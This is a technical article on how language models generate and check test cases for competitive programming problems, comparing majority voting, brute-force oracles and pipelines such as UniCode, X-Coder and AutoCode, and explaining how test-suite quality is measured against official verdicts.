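1. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. The system runs them all on at least 50 inputs of varying sizes.
3. It looks for solutions that print identical outputs on every input. If at least 60% of the solutions agree in this way, which means 10 of the 16, their outputs become the expected ones and the solutions count as correct. Otherwise, the system discards the problem.

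On 3,150 inputs for 64 human-written problems, the voted outputs matched those of the reference solutions 96.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right.

That comparison changes several things at once, since one method runs programs while the other calculates in text, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model while GPT-4o is not. A single QwQ-32B solution would be a fairer baseline and would show how much the other 15 add. The 64 problems also came from experts, so the vote may be less accurate on synthetic problems with unclear statements.

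### What happens to hard problems

The filter kept 380,560 of 1,565,632 synthetic problems, or 24.3%. Some of the problems it removed were contradictory or impossible to solve, and a good filter should remove those. But this filter also removes sound problems that are difficult for the model. The table shows how likely a problem is to pass the filter if the 16 solutions are independent and wrong solutions never agree.

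| Chance that one solution is correct | Kept if 10 of 16 must agree | Kept if 7 of 16 must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 17.5% |

The 60% rule would usually discard a problem that the model solves half the time. The researchers therefore lowered the threshold to 40%, or 7 of 16 solutions, for problems derived from Codeforces problems with a difficulty rating above 1600. This keeps more hard problems, but 40% is not a majority, so two groups of seven solutions could each agree on a different output and both reach the threshold.

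A lower threshold also lets shared mistakes through more easily. If a model solves a problem only 30% of the time, 16 attempts are very unlikely to include ten correct solutions. If ten solutions do agree, they may well share the same mistake. The filter therefore favours problems that the model answers consistently, whether right or wrong.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain which problems the filter kept. It kept about 7% of those derived from the International Olympiad in Informatics and 34% of those derived from the USA Computing Olympiad, though both have hard problems. It also kept only 7% of those derived from LeetCode, which has many easy ones. The filter probably also removes many problems with several right answers.

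A similar pattern appears when models vote on the final answers to reasoning problems. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), Qwen3-4B attempted each of 29,434 problems eight times. On 9% of them, no answer received half the votes. That share rose to 28% among problems where at most six attempts agreed, partly because these problems were selected for low agreement. The paper's remedy is to write easier problems that isolate parts of a hard one. On average, 77% of attempts gave the most common answer on the easier problems, and 54% did on the hard ones.

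### X-Coder: a separate vote on each input

Wu and colleagues take a separate majority vote among the candidates for each input, so the expected outputs in one test suite can come from different majorities. They then use the voted tests to choose the best candidate as a reference solution, and call the procedure dual verification.

To choose the reference solution, the system splits the tests into two halves. It scores each candidate by the tests it passes in the first half, where tests with the largest quarter of input files count four times as much as tests with the smallest quarter. It then checks whether the top-scoring candidate also passes the most tests in the second half. If not, the strict version of the procedure discards the problem.

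To measure accuracy, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write solutions for 500 problems from TACO, with 20 tests each whose correct outputs they knew.

| Number of solutions | Voted outputs that were right | Chosen solutions that passed every true test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% | 84.2% |
| 8 | 94.73% | 85.0% |
| 16 | 95.13% | 85.8% |

The error rate with eight solutions was thus 5.27%. Increasing the number of voters from 4 to 16 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, as one would expect if the solutions share most of the remaining mistakes. On the problems from CodeChef, a contest site, accuracy was 92.80% with 4, 8 and 16 voters.

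Mixing models helped more than adding votes. In a separate experiment, four DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the right output 89.91% of the time. Replacing two of them with solutions from Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, raised this to 92.55% without adding any voters. Doubling the mixed group to eight added only another 0.39 points. (The four DeepSeek-R1 voters had scored 94.39% in the first experiment, so the figures are comparable only within each experiment.)

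An error rate of 5.27% per output is a serious problem when a program must pass every test. If the errors were independent, only about a third of suites with 20 tests would be entirely correct. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same problems. Wu and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors by rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes, so one wrong output lowers a correct program's score but doesn't cause it to be rejected.

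They also had people examine 150 of the synthetic problems. The voted outputs were correct for 87.3% of the problems, and 90.0% of the problems were well defined. Of the incorrect outputs, 94% came from problems that asked for a function without saying how to read the input or print the result, and the expected outputs in their tests were blank. The candidates probably all defined the function and printed nothing, so they agreed on a blank. The researchers added a filter for this fault.

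A further filter discards any problem on which a solution from GPT-5 passes none of the voted tests. This removed about 36.9% of the problems. When a strong model fails every test, it often suggests that the problem is broken or the expected outputs are wrong, but some of the discarded problems may have been very hard.

### Using agreement to choose a program

Agreement can also be used to pick the best candidate. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) studies functional majority voting, which doesn't require any two programs to agree on every input. On each input, a program earns one point for every other program that gives the same output. The program with the most points is chosen.

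Two examples, each with five programs and five inputs, show how this differs from the methods above. In the first, one program is correct and each of the other four fails on a different input. In the second, three programs are copies of Z, two are correct, and one input is an all-negative list.

| Method | Four different faults | Three copies of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on every input, at least 60% | No two programs agree throughout, so the problem is discarded | Z's outputs are accepted |
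| Separate vote on each input | Every output is right | The output for the all-negative list is wrong |
| Functional majority voting | The correct program wins, 16 points to 13 | Z wins, 18 points to 17 |

When the faults are scattered, the looser methods use information that the strict one discards. In the first example, the vote is right on every input even though four of the five programs are wrong. None of the three methods helps when most of the programs share a fault.

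Whole-solution agreement can also waste the votes of slow programs such as S. If these programs time out on long lists, a separate vote on each input can still count their answers on short ones.

Launer and colleagues tested functional majority voting on LiveCodeBench with 64 programs per problem from a small Qwen3 model. On average, 30.8% of the programs were correct, while the program chosen by the vote was correct for 41.2% of the problems. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved more than half of the possible improvement. However, the programs ran on the benchmark's own test inputs, with the expected outputs hidden, so someone with a new problem would have to generate the inputs first.

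Launer and colleagues also trained the model to match the voted outputs. In the best case, programs were correct 36.9% of the time on average after training, but the share of problems with at least one correct program fell to 45.0%. They attribute the drop to the model's programs agreeing on wrong solutions, which training then rewarded.

### Better inputs matter more than the voting rule

*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) examines what happens when a model writes the inputs too. The method groups programs that behave identically on every input, including the type of error if they crash. It then picks the shortest program from the largest group, preferring groups that never crash. To write the inputs, the model first describes ten categories, such as "a list with all negative numbers", then writes five examples of each.

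The table compares this source of inputs with three others on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with EvalPlus's added tests. It shows how often the chosen program was correct, given the same 100 candidates per problem for every source.

| Source of the inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, then examples | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Model writes inputs directly | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
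| Random inputs | 94.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| Examples in the problem statement | 95.0% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other ways of combining the outputs, one of which closely resembles functional majority voting. With the same inputs, the three results were always within 1.4 points of each other, while changing the inputs shifted them by up to 11.3 points. This fits the example of Z, which can't be distinguished from a correct program by any kind of voting unless some input is all negative.

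A common version of majority voting discards every program that crashes on any input, so a single illegal input can eliminate every correct program. This version trailed the best of the other methods by 19 to 52 points. Launer and colleagues also discard programs that crash, but this matters less in their experiment because the benchmark supplied the inputs.

The gain from voting was often small in absolute terms. On HumanEval+, the first valid program from Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 97.0% of the time, and the best voting result was 98.8%. In some settings on MBPP+, the corresponding version of MBPP, voting did slightly worse than taking the first valid program.

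The mistakes also recurred on the same problems. Across 18 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, the method chose a wrong program 119 times when a correct one was available, but on only 52 different problems. In 88 of the 119 cases, a single program that the model generated without random sampling was correct. The method missed the correct programs because they were not the most common, and drawing more samples from the same model would not reliably change that.

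### Fifteen outvoted answers

Xie and colleagues found model solutions outvoting a correct answer. For 41 recent Codeforces problems, they used the output of accepted human solutions as the expected output. A panel of model-written solutions that had all passed the public examples then voted on the output for 1,795 of the inputs.

In 15 cases, a different output received more votes than the human one, but the researchers concluded each time that the human output was right. Thirteen of the cases came from one problem, where brute-force solutions confirmed the human outputs. The other two came from a second problem whose inputs were too large for brute force, so the researchers relied on other arguments.

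Only 15 of the 1,795 outputs chosen by vote were wrong (0.8%), which is a good result. But the programs that voted had already passed a filter, and most model solutions that passed it were probably correct, since the researchers identified only 63 of the 596 in the experiment as wrong. Voting among unfiltered programs on harder problems could do much worse. The errors were also concentrated, with 13 on one problem. The suites averaged about 44 inputs per problem, so those 13 could make up a large part of that problem's suite.

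Choosing voters from different sources reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the same audit, a model-written solver for an AtCoder problem was based on the same misreading of the statement as the faulty human submissions it was supposed to check. A brute-force solution exposed the mistake, which is a reason to compare voters with such a program on small inputs before counting their votes.

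## Can a slow, simple solution supply the expected output?

Contest setters usually check a fast solution by writing a slow one as well, running both on thousands of small inputs, and stopping at the first input where the outputs differ. This is called stress testing. *AutoCode* has a model follow the same routine.

For *Maximum Subarray Sum*, suppose a fast program, Z, fails on all-negative lists, and a slow one, S, tries every subarray. Both print 9 for the list −1, 3, −2, 5, 3, −5, 2, 2. But if the test lists have one to five numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, about 19% of the lists are all negative, and twenty lists reveal the bug about 99% of the time. The first mismatch might come from the list −4, where S prints −4 and Z prints 0. A mismatch proves only that at least one program is wrong, but an input this short is easy to check by hand.

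If the setter replaces Z with the correct one-pass program, the outputs match on every list. The setter can then use that program to get the answer for a list of 200,000 numbers. This assumes that a program that makes no mistakes on thousands of small lists also makes none on a large one.

### Why the slow program should be easier to write

A slow program helps with a new problem only if a model can write it more reliably than a fast one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this approach in *ALGO*, arguing that the slow program is far easier to write because it has to be correct but not fast, and an exhaustive search solves most algorithmic problems when there is no time limit.

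S, for example, is almost a literal translation of the problem statement, whereas writing the one-pass program takes an insight that isn't in the statement.

*ALGO* divides the work between a "verifier" and a "coder". The verifier prompts a model once per problem for an exhaustive solution. The coder, which can be any code-writing method, proposes programs. The system runs each program and the exhaustive solution on the same test inputs, and the coder can use the results to write its next attempt.

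According to Zhang and colleagues, the exhaustive solutions were correct in 88% of cases. On CodeContests, ALGO's first submission was correct eight times as often as with Codex alone and 2.6 times as often as with CodeT. CodeT's rate was 2.1%, so ALGO's was roughly 5.5%. Most problems remained unsolved because an oracle can only identify a correct program if the coder has written one. On problems the models had not seen, ALGO's pass rate was 1.3 times that of ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which can also run code.

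With an 88% success rate, about one problem in eight still has a wrong oracle. That error rate is tolerable when choosing among candidate programs, but a benchmark would reject correct programs on those problems.

### UniCode: filter the candidates, then vote

The brute-force solution can also decide which programs get a vote. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniCode*, needed tests for a benchmark of 492 problems that models had made by altering or combining existing ones, so there were no human solutions to run. Their system works as follows:

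1. A model produces 20 random inputs, 20 adversarial ones (such as extreme lengths and boundary values) and 10 small, tricky ones. A validator removes any that break the rules.
2. The model writes several brute-force programs, and the system uses the outputs they agree on as the expected outputs for small inputs.
3. The model writes a number of fast candidate solutions. The system drops any candidate that disagrees with the brute-force output on even one small input.
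4. The remaining candidates run on the large inputs. An output becomes the expected one if more than half of them print it.
5. If no output has a majority, a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o4-mini judges between the two most common ones. If it can't decide, the system discards the input.

In the earlier example of a failed vote, three copies of Z outvoted two correct programs. With S, the system would drop those copies, because they would print 0 for the list −1 and S would print −1. The two correct programs would then determine the expected output for every large input.

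A new problem also has no time limit, so Zheng and colleagues set one at three times the running time of the fastest validated solution. This allows for slower programs that use a sound method.

The table compares the full system with partial versions, to measure what each step contributes, and with the rule from *rStar-Coder*, which requires whole solutions to agree on every input. The comparison uses 80 human-written problems from TestCase-Eval, each with about 200 correct and wrong submissions. Every suite has 50 tests.

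| Source of the expected outputs | Inputs | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | Problems with a validated suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rStar-Coder*'s rule, unfiltered candidates | Random | 86.9% | 80.2% | 94.3% |
| Brute force alone | Small random | 91.9% | 81.5% | 98.2% |
| Vote on each input, unfiltered candidates | All kinds | 86.7% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| Vote on each input, filtered candidates | All kinds | 93.8% | 84.3% | 92.8% |
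| Whole pipeline | All kinds | 94.5% | 86.0% | 94.8% |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest comparison, because they differ only in the filter. With filtering, the tests rejected 6.2% of correct programs instead of 13.3%, but caught about one percentage point fewer of the wrong programs. The researchers attribute the drop in rejections to fewer mistakes shared by several fast programs, and report that the filter reduced the rate of these correlated failures from 18.7% to 5.2%.

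Brute force alone accepted more correct programs than either unfiltered vote, which supports the idea that a model writes slow programs more reliably. But it caught fewer wrong programs than the whole pipeline. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the adversarial and tricky inputs. Input size probably matters too, since small inputs can't expose a program whose only fault is slowness.

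The whole pipeline beat *rStar-Coder*'s rule by 7.6 points on correct programs and 5.8 points on wrong ones. The two differ in their inputs, filtering and voting, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed. Voting on each input separately seems to have done little by itself to keep correct programs from being rejected. Without filtering, the two voting methods accepted nearly the same share of correct programs (86.9% and 86.7%), although harder inputs in the second case may have hidden a small gain.

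### What 94.5% correct means

In *UniCode*, "correctness" is the share of correct submissions that pass all 50 tests of a suite, so one wrong expected output is enough to lower this score. The figures in the table are therefore not directly comparable to the similar figures for vote accuracy in *X-Coder*, which counted single expected outputs.

The 94.5% figure is the chance that a whole suite of 50 tests is right. If errors were independent, a single test would have to be right about 99.9% of the time to reach that figure. Under the same assumption, if each test had a 94.5% chance of being right, only about 6% of suites would have no faulty test (0.945⁵⁰). The 94.8% in the last column is the share of problems for which the pipeline produced a suite that passed all its validation checks, and some of those suites can still contain mistakes.

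The errors are probably far from independent. In another experiment, on 48 problems with 960 human solutions, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of tests per problem:

| Tests per problem | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 77.0% |
| 25 | 95.8% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 94.0% | 87.5% |
| 80 | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| 120 | 91.7% | 90.0% |

With 10 tests, 2.1% of correct programs failed. If each test carried its own independent risk of error, about 22% would fail with 120 tests, but only 8.3% did, probably because mistakes are concentrated in a few problems. Most of the pass rates would fit that explanation exactly. They would be 97.9%, 95.8% and 91.7% if every correct program failed on one, two or four of the 48 problems and none failed on the rest.

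An average of 94.5% could mean that the tests for every problem reject a few correct programs, or that a handful of problems are impossible to pass. The second kind of error is easier to find because it shows up as a problem that no program solves. Zheng and colleagues examined 115 new problems in their benchmark that every model had failed, and removed nine because of ambiguous examples or flawed tests.

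The table also shows that going from 50 to 120 tests caught another 2.5% of wrong programs but rejected another 2.3% of correct ones, so the researchers settled on 50.

### AutoCode: checking a problem before anyone has solved it

*AutoCode* compares a fast solution with a brute-force one to decide whether a newly written problem is sound. The system picks a random Codeforces problem with a difficulty rating below 2200, and a model adds, removes or changes some of its conditions. The model then writes the new statement and both solutions, with the fast one as the reference. The system generates a full set of tests, covering small cases thoroughly, and runs both solutions on all of them. It accepts the problem only if the checker finds the two solutions' outputs consistent on every test.

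The system does not reject a problem when the brute-force solution runs out of time on a test. Otherwise it would reject nearly every problem that needs a fast algorithm. But the expected outputs for the large tests then come from the fast solution alone, with no independent check.

*AutoCode* reports that this filtered out "27% of error-prone problems" and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. The wording is ambiguous, but the numbers are consistent only if the 27% is a share of all the problems. Out of 100 problems, 86 would start with a correct reference solution and 14 with a wrong one. Removing 27 would leave 73 problems, about 69 with correct solutions and four with wrong ones.

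On that reading, the check removed about ten of the 14 wrong solutions, along with about 17 correct ones. Some of those 17 may have had a wrong brute-force solution or a faulty checker. This is a reasonable trade for someone inventing problems, because a model can always write more problems, but it would be a worse one for someone who needs tests for a fixed set.

The remaining four wrong solutions matter more. They agreed with a brute-force solution on every test it could finish, so either both programs were wrong in the same way or the mistake appeared only on tests the brute-force solution couldn't finish.

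### When the brute-force solution is wrong

A brute-force solution is easier to write, but models don't always get it right. In *CP-AGENT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get it wrong in a system that solves contest problems and writes extra tests to check its own programs. For each problem, the system samples 16 brute-force programs and runs them on up to 32 inputs. It keeps an input only if at least nine programs print the same output.

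On 167 recent problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult contest problems, this approach often produced no tests. The share of problems with at least one test was 39.5% with GPT-4o, 68.3% with Qwen3-235B and 70.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to the quality of the brute-force programs, so even writing a slow, simple solution can be too hard for some models.

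The tests kept after the vote also contained mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat's tests on 117 programs that a different model had written and that had passed the public examples.

| Official verdict | Failed the generated tests | Passed the generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 51 wrong programs | 40 | 11 |
| 66 correct programs | 19 | 47 |

The tests were still useful for choosing a program: 43.6% of all the programs were wrong, compared with 19.0% of those that passed. But the tests also rejected 28.8% of the correct programs, so agreement among brute-force programs doesn't guarantee a correct test. That rejection rate is about five times the rate for UniCode's whole pipeline, but the two systems used different models and problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much UniCode's extra steps help.

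One of the 19 wrongly rejected programs used a short formula to solve Codeforces problem 2098B, about choosing where to buy an apartment, but failed several generated tests. Either those test inputs were illegal, or at least nine brute-force programs had agreed on a wrong output. The agent treated the failure as a possible bug and wrote new brute-force checks on small cases, including ones with repeated values. The agent found no real counterexample and kept the formula, which the official judge accepted.

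Wang and colleagues then reran all 19 cases with and without the generated tests. The agent solved the same 14 and failed the same five either way, so the false alarms never changed the outcome, though they added an average of 5.64 steps in the 14 successful cases. An agent can recover from a false alarm because it can check whether the test is wrong, but a benchmark that used the same tests would mark the correct programs as wrong.

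### Misreadings that both programs share

Exhaustive search protects against a faulty shortcut, but it doesn't help if the program searches for the wrong thing. Suppose the model overlooks the word "non-empty" and writes a version of S that starts its best total at 0. This version prints 0 for every all-negative list, as Z does, so stress testing finds no difference between them.

Filtering with such a program can be worse than not filtering. If four of five candidates are correct and the fifth is Z, an ordinary vote gives the right output for an all-negative list, but a filter based on the faulty version of S would drop the four correct programs and keep Z. UniCode reduces this risk by comparing several brute-force programs, which helps only if most of them follow a correct reading of the statement.

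This is a particular concern for altered problems. Zheng and colleagues found that models often fall back on the logic of the original problem. They argue that brute-force programs avoid such shared flaws by searching exhaustively. That should hold when the flaw is a memorised shortcut that no longer works, but it may not when the problem's rules have changed.

One example changes the task from finding the longest increasing subsequence to finding the longest non-decreasing one, which allows equal neighbours. For the list 2, 2, the correct length changes from 1 to 2. A brute-force program could try every subsequence and still print 1 if it kept the old condition.

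People can catch some of these errors. Five experienced competitive programmers reviewed 113 of UniCode's problems and judged 98.2% of them valid. Most of the rest had minor ambiguities in the output format. A clear problem statement makes a shared misreading less likely, but a model can still misread it.

### Faults and problems beyond its reach

A program can also be right on every small input and wrong on a large one. Suppose a one-pass program for the running example reserves memory for only 100,000 numbers. It agrees with S on every short list but may crash on a full-size one. In UniCode's vote on large inputs, the other survivors can outvote this program if most of them don't have the same fault. *AutoCode* takes its large outputs from a single fast solution, so it has no vote to catch the fault.

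Short lists of large values can expose some faults that seem to need large inputs. The sum in the running example can reach 2×10¹⁴, far more than a 32-bit integer can hold (about 2.1×10⁹). A program that uses 32-bit integers works on short lists of small numbers, but three numbers of 10⁹ each make it overflow. A good stress test therefore uses short lists with numbers from the whole permitted range.

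How large an input the slow program can handle depends on what it has to enumerate. Zheng and colleagues allow a brute-force program 50 seconds, ten times as long as a fast one, and assume 10⁸ steps per second. That gives it 5×10⁹ steps:

- A program that takes n² steps can handle an input of about 70,000 items.
- A program that tries every subset, which takes 2ⁿ steps, can handle about 32 items.
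- A program that tries every ordering, which takes n! steps, can handle 12.

S needs only about n²/2 steps, so it could process a list of about 100,000 numbers in the same time. It could also produce the expected output for a full-size list in a few minutes, which is acceptable because the contest's time limit applies only to contestants. Waiting longer hardly helps when a solution must try every subset or ordering, because each additional item doubles the time for subsets, and going from 12 to 13 items multiplies the time for orderings by 13.

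Some problems have no obvious list of possibilities to try. If the task is to find the point in a plane with the smallest total distance to a set of towns, there are infinitely many points to check. A program could try the points on a fine grid, but its answer would only be approximate. Generating correct expected outputs also remains a challenge for problems that combine several steps, according to Zheng and colleagues.

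*Solvita* can therefore use several kinds of reference solver besides brute force. One is dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems. The system chooses a kind that has worked on similar problems, checks that the resulting program gives the correct outputs for the public examples, and switches to another kind if too few of the generated tests pass a separate check.

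## How is the quality of a test suite measured, and against what truth?

A test suite sorts programs into those that pass and those that fail, so researchers can score it the way doctors score a medical test. They run it on programs already labelled correct or wrong, usually by the official verdicts of a contest platform, and count four groups:

- correct programs that pass (TP, for "true positives")
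- correct programs that fail (FN, "false negatives")
- wrong programs that fail (TN, "true negatives")
- wrong programs that pass (FP, "false positives")

Suppose a suite passes 95% of correct programs and fails 90% of wrong ones. The table shows its scores on two collections of 2,000 programs, one where half are correct and one where 5% are.

| Measure | Formula | Half correct | 5% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
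| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90.5% | 33.3% |
| Consistency | (TP + TN) / all programs | 92.5% | 90.3% |

The suite is equally good in both columns, but its precision drops from about 90% to 33%. In the second collection, 190 wrong programs pass and only 95 correct ones do. If π is the share of programs that are correct,

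precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)(1 − TNR)).

Consistency also depends on the mix of programs. A suite that rejected every program would score 95% on the second collection, higher than the useful suite's 90.3%.

He and colleagues measured higher precision for test suites when the programs came from stronger models. On the hardest problems, the precision of their own tests was 55.88% for programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 59.68% for the 14B version and 82.37% for GPT-4o. The much weaker tests in TACO had 17.83%, 34.07% and 63.31% for the same three models. The base rate probably explains much of this pattern, since a stronger model writes more correct programs and any suite therefore looks more precise on its output.

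The first two rates don't depend on the mix of correct and wrong programs, but either one alone is easy to maximise. Wang and colleagues scored suites on up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem, 1.72 million in all. For about 4,000 CodeContests problems, the tests reject nearly every correct program but also have a true negative rate of at least 90%. Ranking suites only by the wrong programs they catch would place these among the best in the dataset.

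### Different names for the same measure

He et al. call the true positive rate "recall", and the *UniCode* paper calls it "correctness". Yang et al.'s benchmark calls the true negative rate "fault coverage", and *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) calls it "CwB". *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) uses "false negative" for a wrong program that passes the tests, which is usually called a false positive. Its usage makes sense if a positive result means finding a bug.

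The term "false positive rate" needs the most care because it is defined in two ways. AlphaCode's 4% was the share of passing programs that were wrong, which is one minus precision. The 1.3% in *AutoCode* was the share of wrong programs that passed, which is one minus the true negative rate. For the suite in the table, the first definition gives 9.5% and the second gives 10% when half the programs are correct. When 5% are correct, the first gives 67% and the second still gives 10%.

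Suites also differ in size, and a larger one has more chances to catch a fault. Xie and colleagues therefore report cov@k, the share of a pool of wrong programs that k inputs, picked at random from the suite, would kill on average. If m of a suite's n inputs kill a certain program, the chance that at least one of them is among the k is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

and cov@k is the average of this over the pool. Suppose one of 50 inputs is an all-negative list and ten others are full-size lists. Ten random inputs then catch Z, which fails only on all-negative lists, 20% of the time, and S, which is only too slow, about 92% of the time. For a pool of just these two programs, cov@10 is 56% and cov@50 is 100%.

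Averaging adds another difference. Some papers pool all submissions, which gives popular problems more weight, while others average over problems.

### Which wrong programs?

Even a suite's true negative rate depends on which wrong programs are in the pool. In the data from He and colleagues, 14.9% of the wrong programs written by humans were too slow, compared with 30.0% of those written by models. A suite that tested only short lists would miss these slow programs, so if it caught every other fault, it would score 85.1% on the human programs and 70.0% on the model programs.

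The source of the programs can change which suite looks better. On programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the tests of He and colleagues had an average precision of 79.21%, compared with 61.00% for TACO's. On human submissions, TACO's tests had slightly higher precision, at 81.47% compared with 79.08%, but they passed only 80.77% of the correct programs, while the tests of He and colleagues passed 93.03%. The human submissions came from a different set of problems, so the reversal may not be due only to who wrote the programs. But the reversal is consistent with the numbers of slow programs, since TACO's inputs are mostly small.

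The targeted task of Yang and colleagues shows a similar reversal. Qwen3-32B was the best model overall, scoring 43.8% to Llama-3.1-70B's 34.3%, but on programs that were too slow, Llama scored 27.7% and Qwen 21.2%. A benchmark made up mostly of slow programs would have ranked Llama above Qwen.

Pools also differ in how well the faults are hidden. UOJ-Bench, introduced in *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses real submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a contest platform. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge programs and write inputs that break the wrong ones. It tested the model on two groups of wrong programs from UOJ-Bench: 479 that the standard tests had caught, and 1,046 that had passed those tests but failed on an input another user found later. The model broke 61.48% of the first group and 50.66% of the second.

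Both groups contain only wrong programs, so a judge that rejected everything would get every verdict right. Deng and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark from 900 programs for USA Computing Olympiad problems, a third of them correct. They chose wrong programs with a range of official scores, from those that fail most tests to those that pass nearly all of them.

### Do suites built by models miss human mistakes?

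Tests written by a model may mostly catch the kinds of mistakes that models make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed faults in human programs much more often than faults in model programs. The model programs' error patterns formed tight clusters when plotted, while those of the human programs were widely scattered. Models' solutions also passed tests from the same model easily but did much worse on AtCoder's official tests.

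Such suites also miss mistakes in model-written programs. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, whose judge rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. This is evidence that the tests were too weak, but not that they were biased towards one kind of author.

The proposed remedy, SAGA, has a model study human programs before it writes scripts that generate test inputs. The model reads ten correct solutions per problem to see which special cases people handle. It also compares wrong submissions with the same person's later correct version and looks for inputs on which the two give different outputs. A correct solution then supplies the expected outputs.

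Ma and colleagues use two measures. The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that a suite catches. Verifier accuracy is the share of problems whose suite catches every known wrong program. The table gives both for suites of 50 tests, on 270 recent problems with an average of 41 wrong human submissions each.

| Source of the inputs | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 81.07% | 16.72% |
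| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| SAGA, wrong submissions and their corrections only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| SAGA, both | 90.62% | 32.58% |

The same suites have a detection rate of 90.62% but a verifier accuracy of only 32.58%, because missing one wrong program is enough to fail a problem. If every wrong program had an independent 90.62% chance of being caught, a suite would catch all 41 less than 2% of the time, so the misses must be concentrated in some of the problems. Verifier accuracy also tends to fall as people collect more wrong programs, even if the tests stay the same.

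Neither measure checks whether a suite accepts correct programs, so a suite that rejected every program would score 100% on both. That is unlikely with SAGA because it uses a correct solution to produce the expected outputs, but illegal inputs could still cause a suite to reject correct programs, and these figures would not show it.

Some of SAGA's lead may also come from overlap between the wrong submissions it uses and those that score it. Ma and colleagues give the same average for both, 41.41 per problem. If these are the same submissions, SAGA was given some of the faults it is scored on finding. Such overlap can't explain the gain from correct solutions alone, which is more than nine points of verifier accuracy. Liang and colleagues recommend testing trained generators on held-out problems and independently constructed faults, and the same check would help here.

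Ma and colleagues also explain why adding random tests brings less and less. Let p be the average chance that one test catches a wrong program, and ρ the average correlation between tests. They treat n correlated tests as if they were only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which gives a detection rate of about

1 − (1 − p)^(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, 50 tests catch about 85% of wrong programs, 100 tests catch 87%, and no number of tests catches more than 89%. This limit comes from the approximation, since independent random inputs would eventually catch any program they have some chance of catching, although for Z and lists of 50 numbers that would take about 10¹⁵ lists. In practice the curve flattens, and on the AtCoder problems in the larger collection, 50 SAGA tests caught 93.81% of wrong programs while 100 random tests caught 82.85%.

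### Wrong programs with an official "accepted"

All these measures require knowing which programs are really correct. To find out, He et al. ran programs on AtCoder's released tests and submitted programs to Codeforces, while Wang et al. used the labels that came with contestants' submissions. Both groups treated the official verdict as the truth, though that verdict is itself only the result of a test suite.

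Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Who Judges the Judge*, before language models wrote many tests. They ran 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems (from AtCoder, according to Hort and Moonen) on additional, randomly generated inputs. They found 3,440 bugs, or roughly one for every 157 solutions, and for 43.4% of the problems at least one accepted solution was wrong. For 88.2% of the wrong solutions, the official tests had run every line without revealing the fault.

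Random testing can find such programs, but some of the disagreements it produces may come from invalid inputs or a wrong majority. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues published an audit that separately checks each claim that a program is wrong.

### The AtCoder audit

Xie and colleagues chose 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty, each with only one correct output per input. For each problem they took the first 200 accepted and the first 300 rejected C++ submissions that compiled, or all of them if there were fewer. This gave 20,375 accepted submissions.

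Five coding agents then wrote tests. Three ran their makers' own models: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two used DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent received the problem statement and one accepted human solution, and could submit up to 50 inputs per problem. The agents had no access to the official tests, the verdicts or the submissions under audit, so they could not tailor their tests to a particular submission.

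When an accepted submission failed on an agent's input, the researchers counted it as wrong only after several checks:

1. The expected output is the one that most of eight accepted human solutions print. The solution shown to the agent is one of the eight, so it cannot decide the vote alone.
2. A validator must accept the input. A model wrote it from the problem statement without seeing the inputs it would judge, and the researchers used it only if it accepted every official input and rejected an empty file.
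3. The submission must fail in the same way each time it runs on a fixed machine.
4. If a larger sample of accepted submissions mostly agrees with the accused program, the researchers withdraw the accusation. Brute-force solutions settle disputes where they are fast enough.
5. Acceptable rounding differences don't count as failures.

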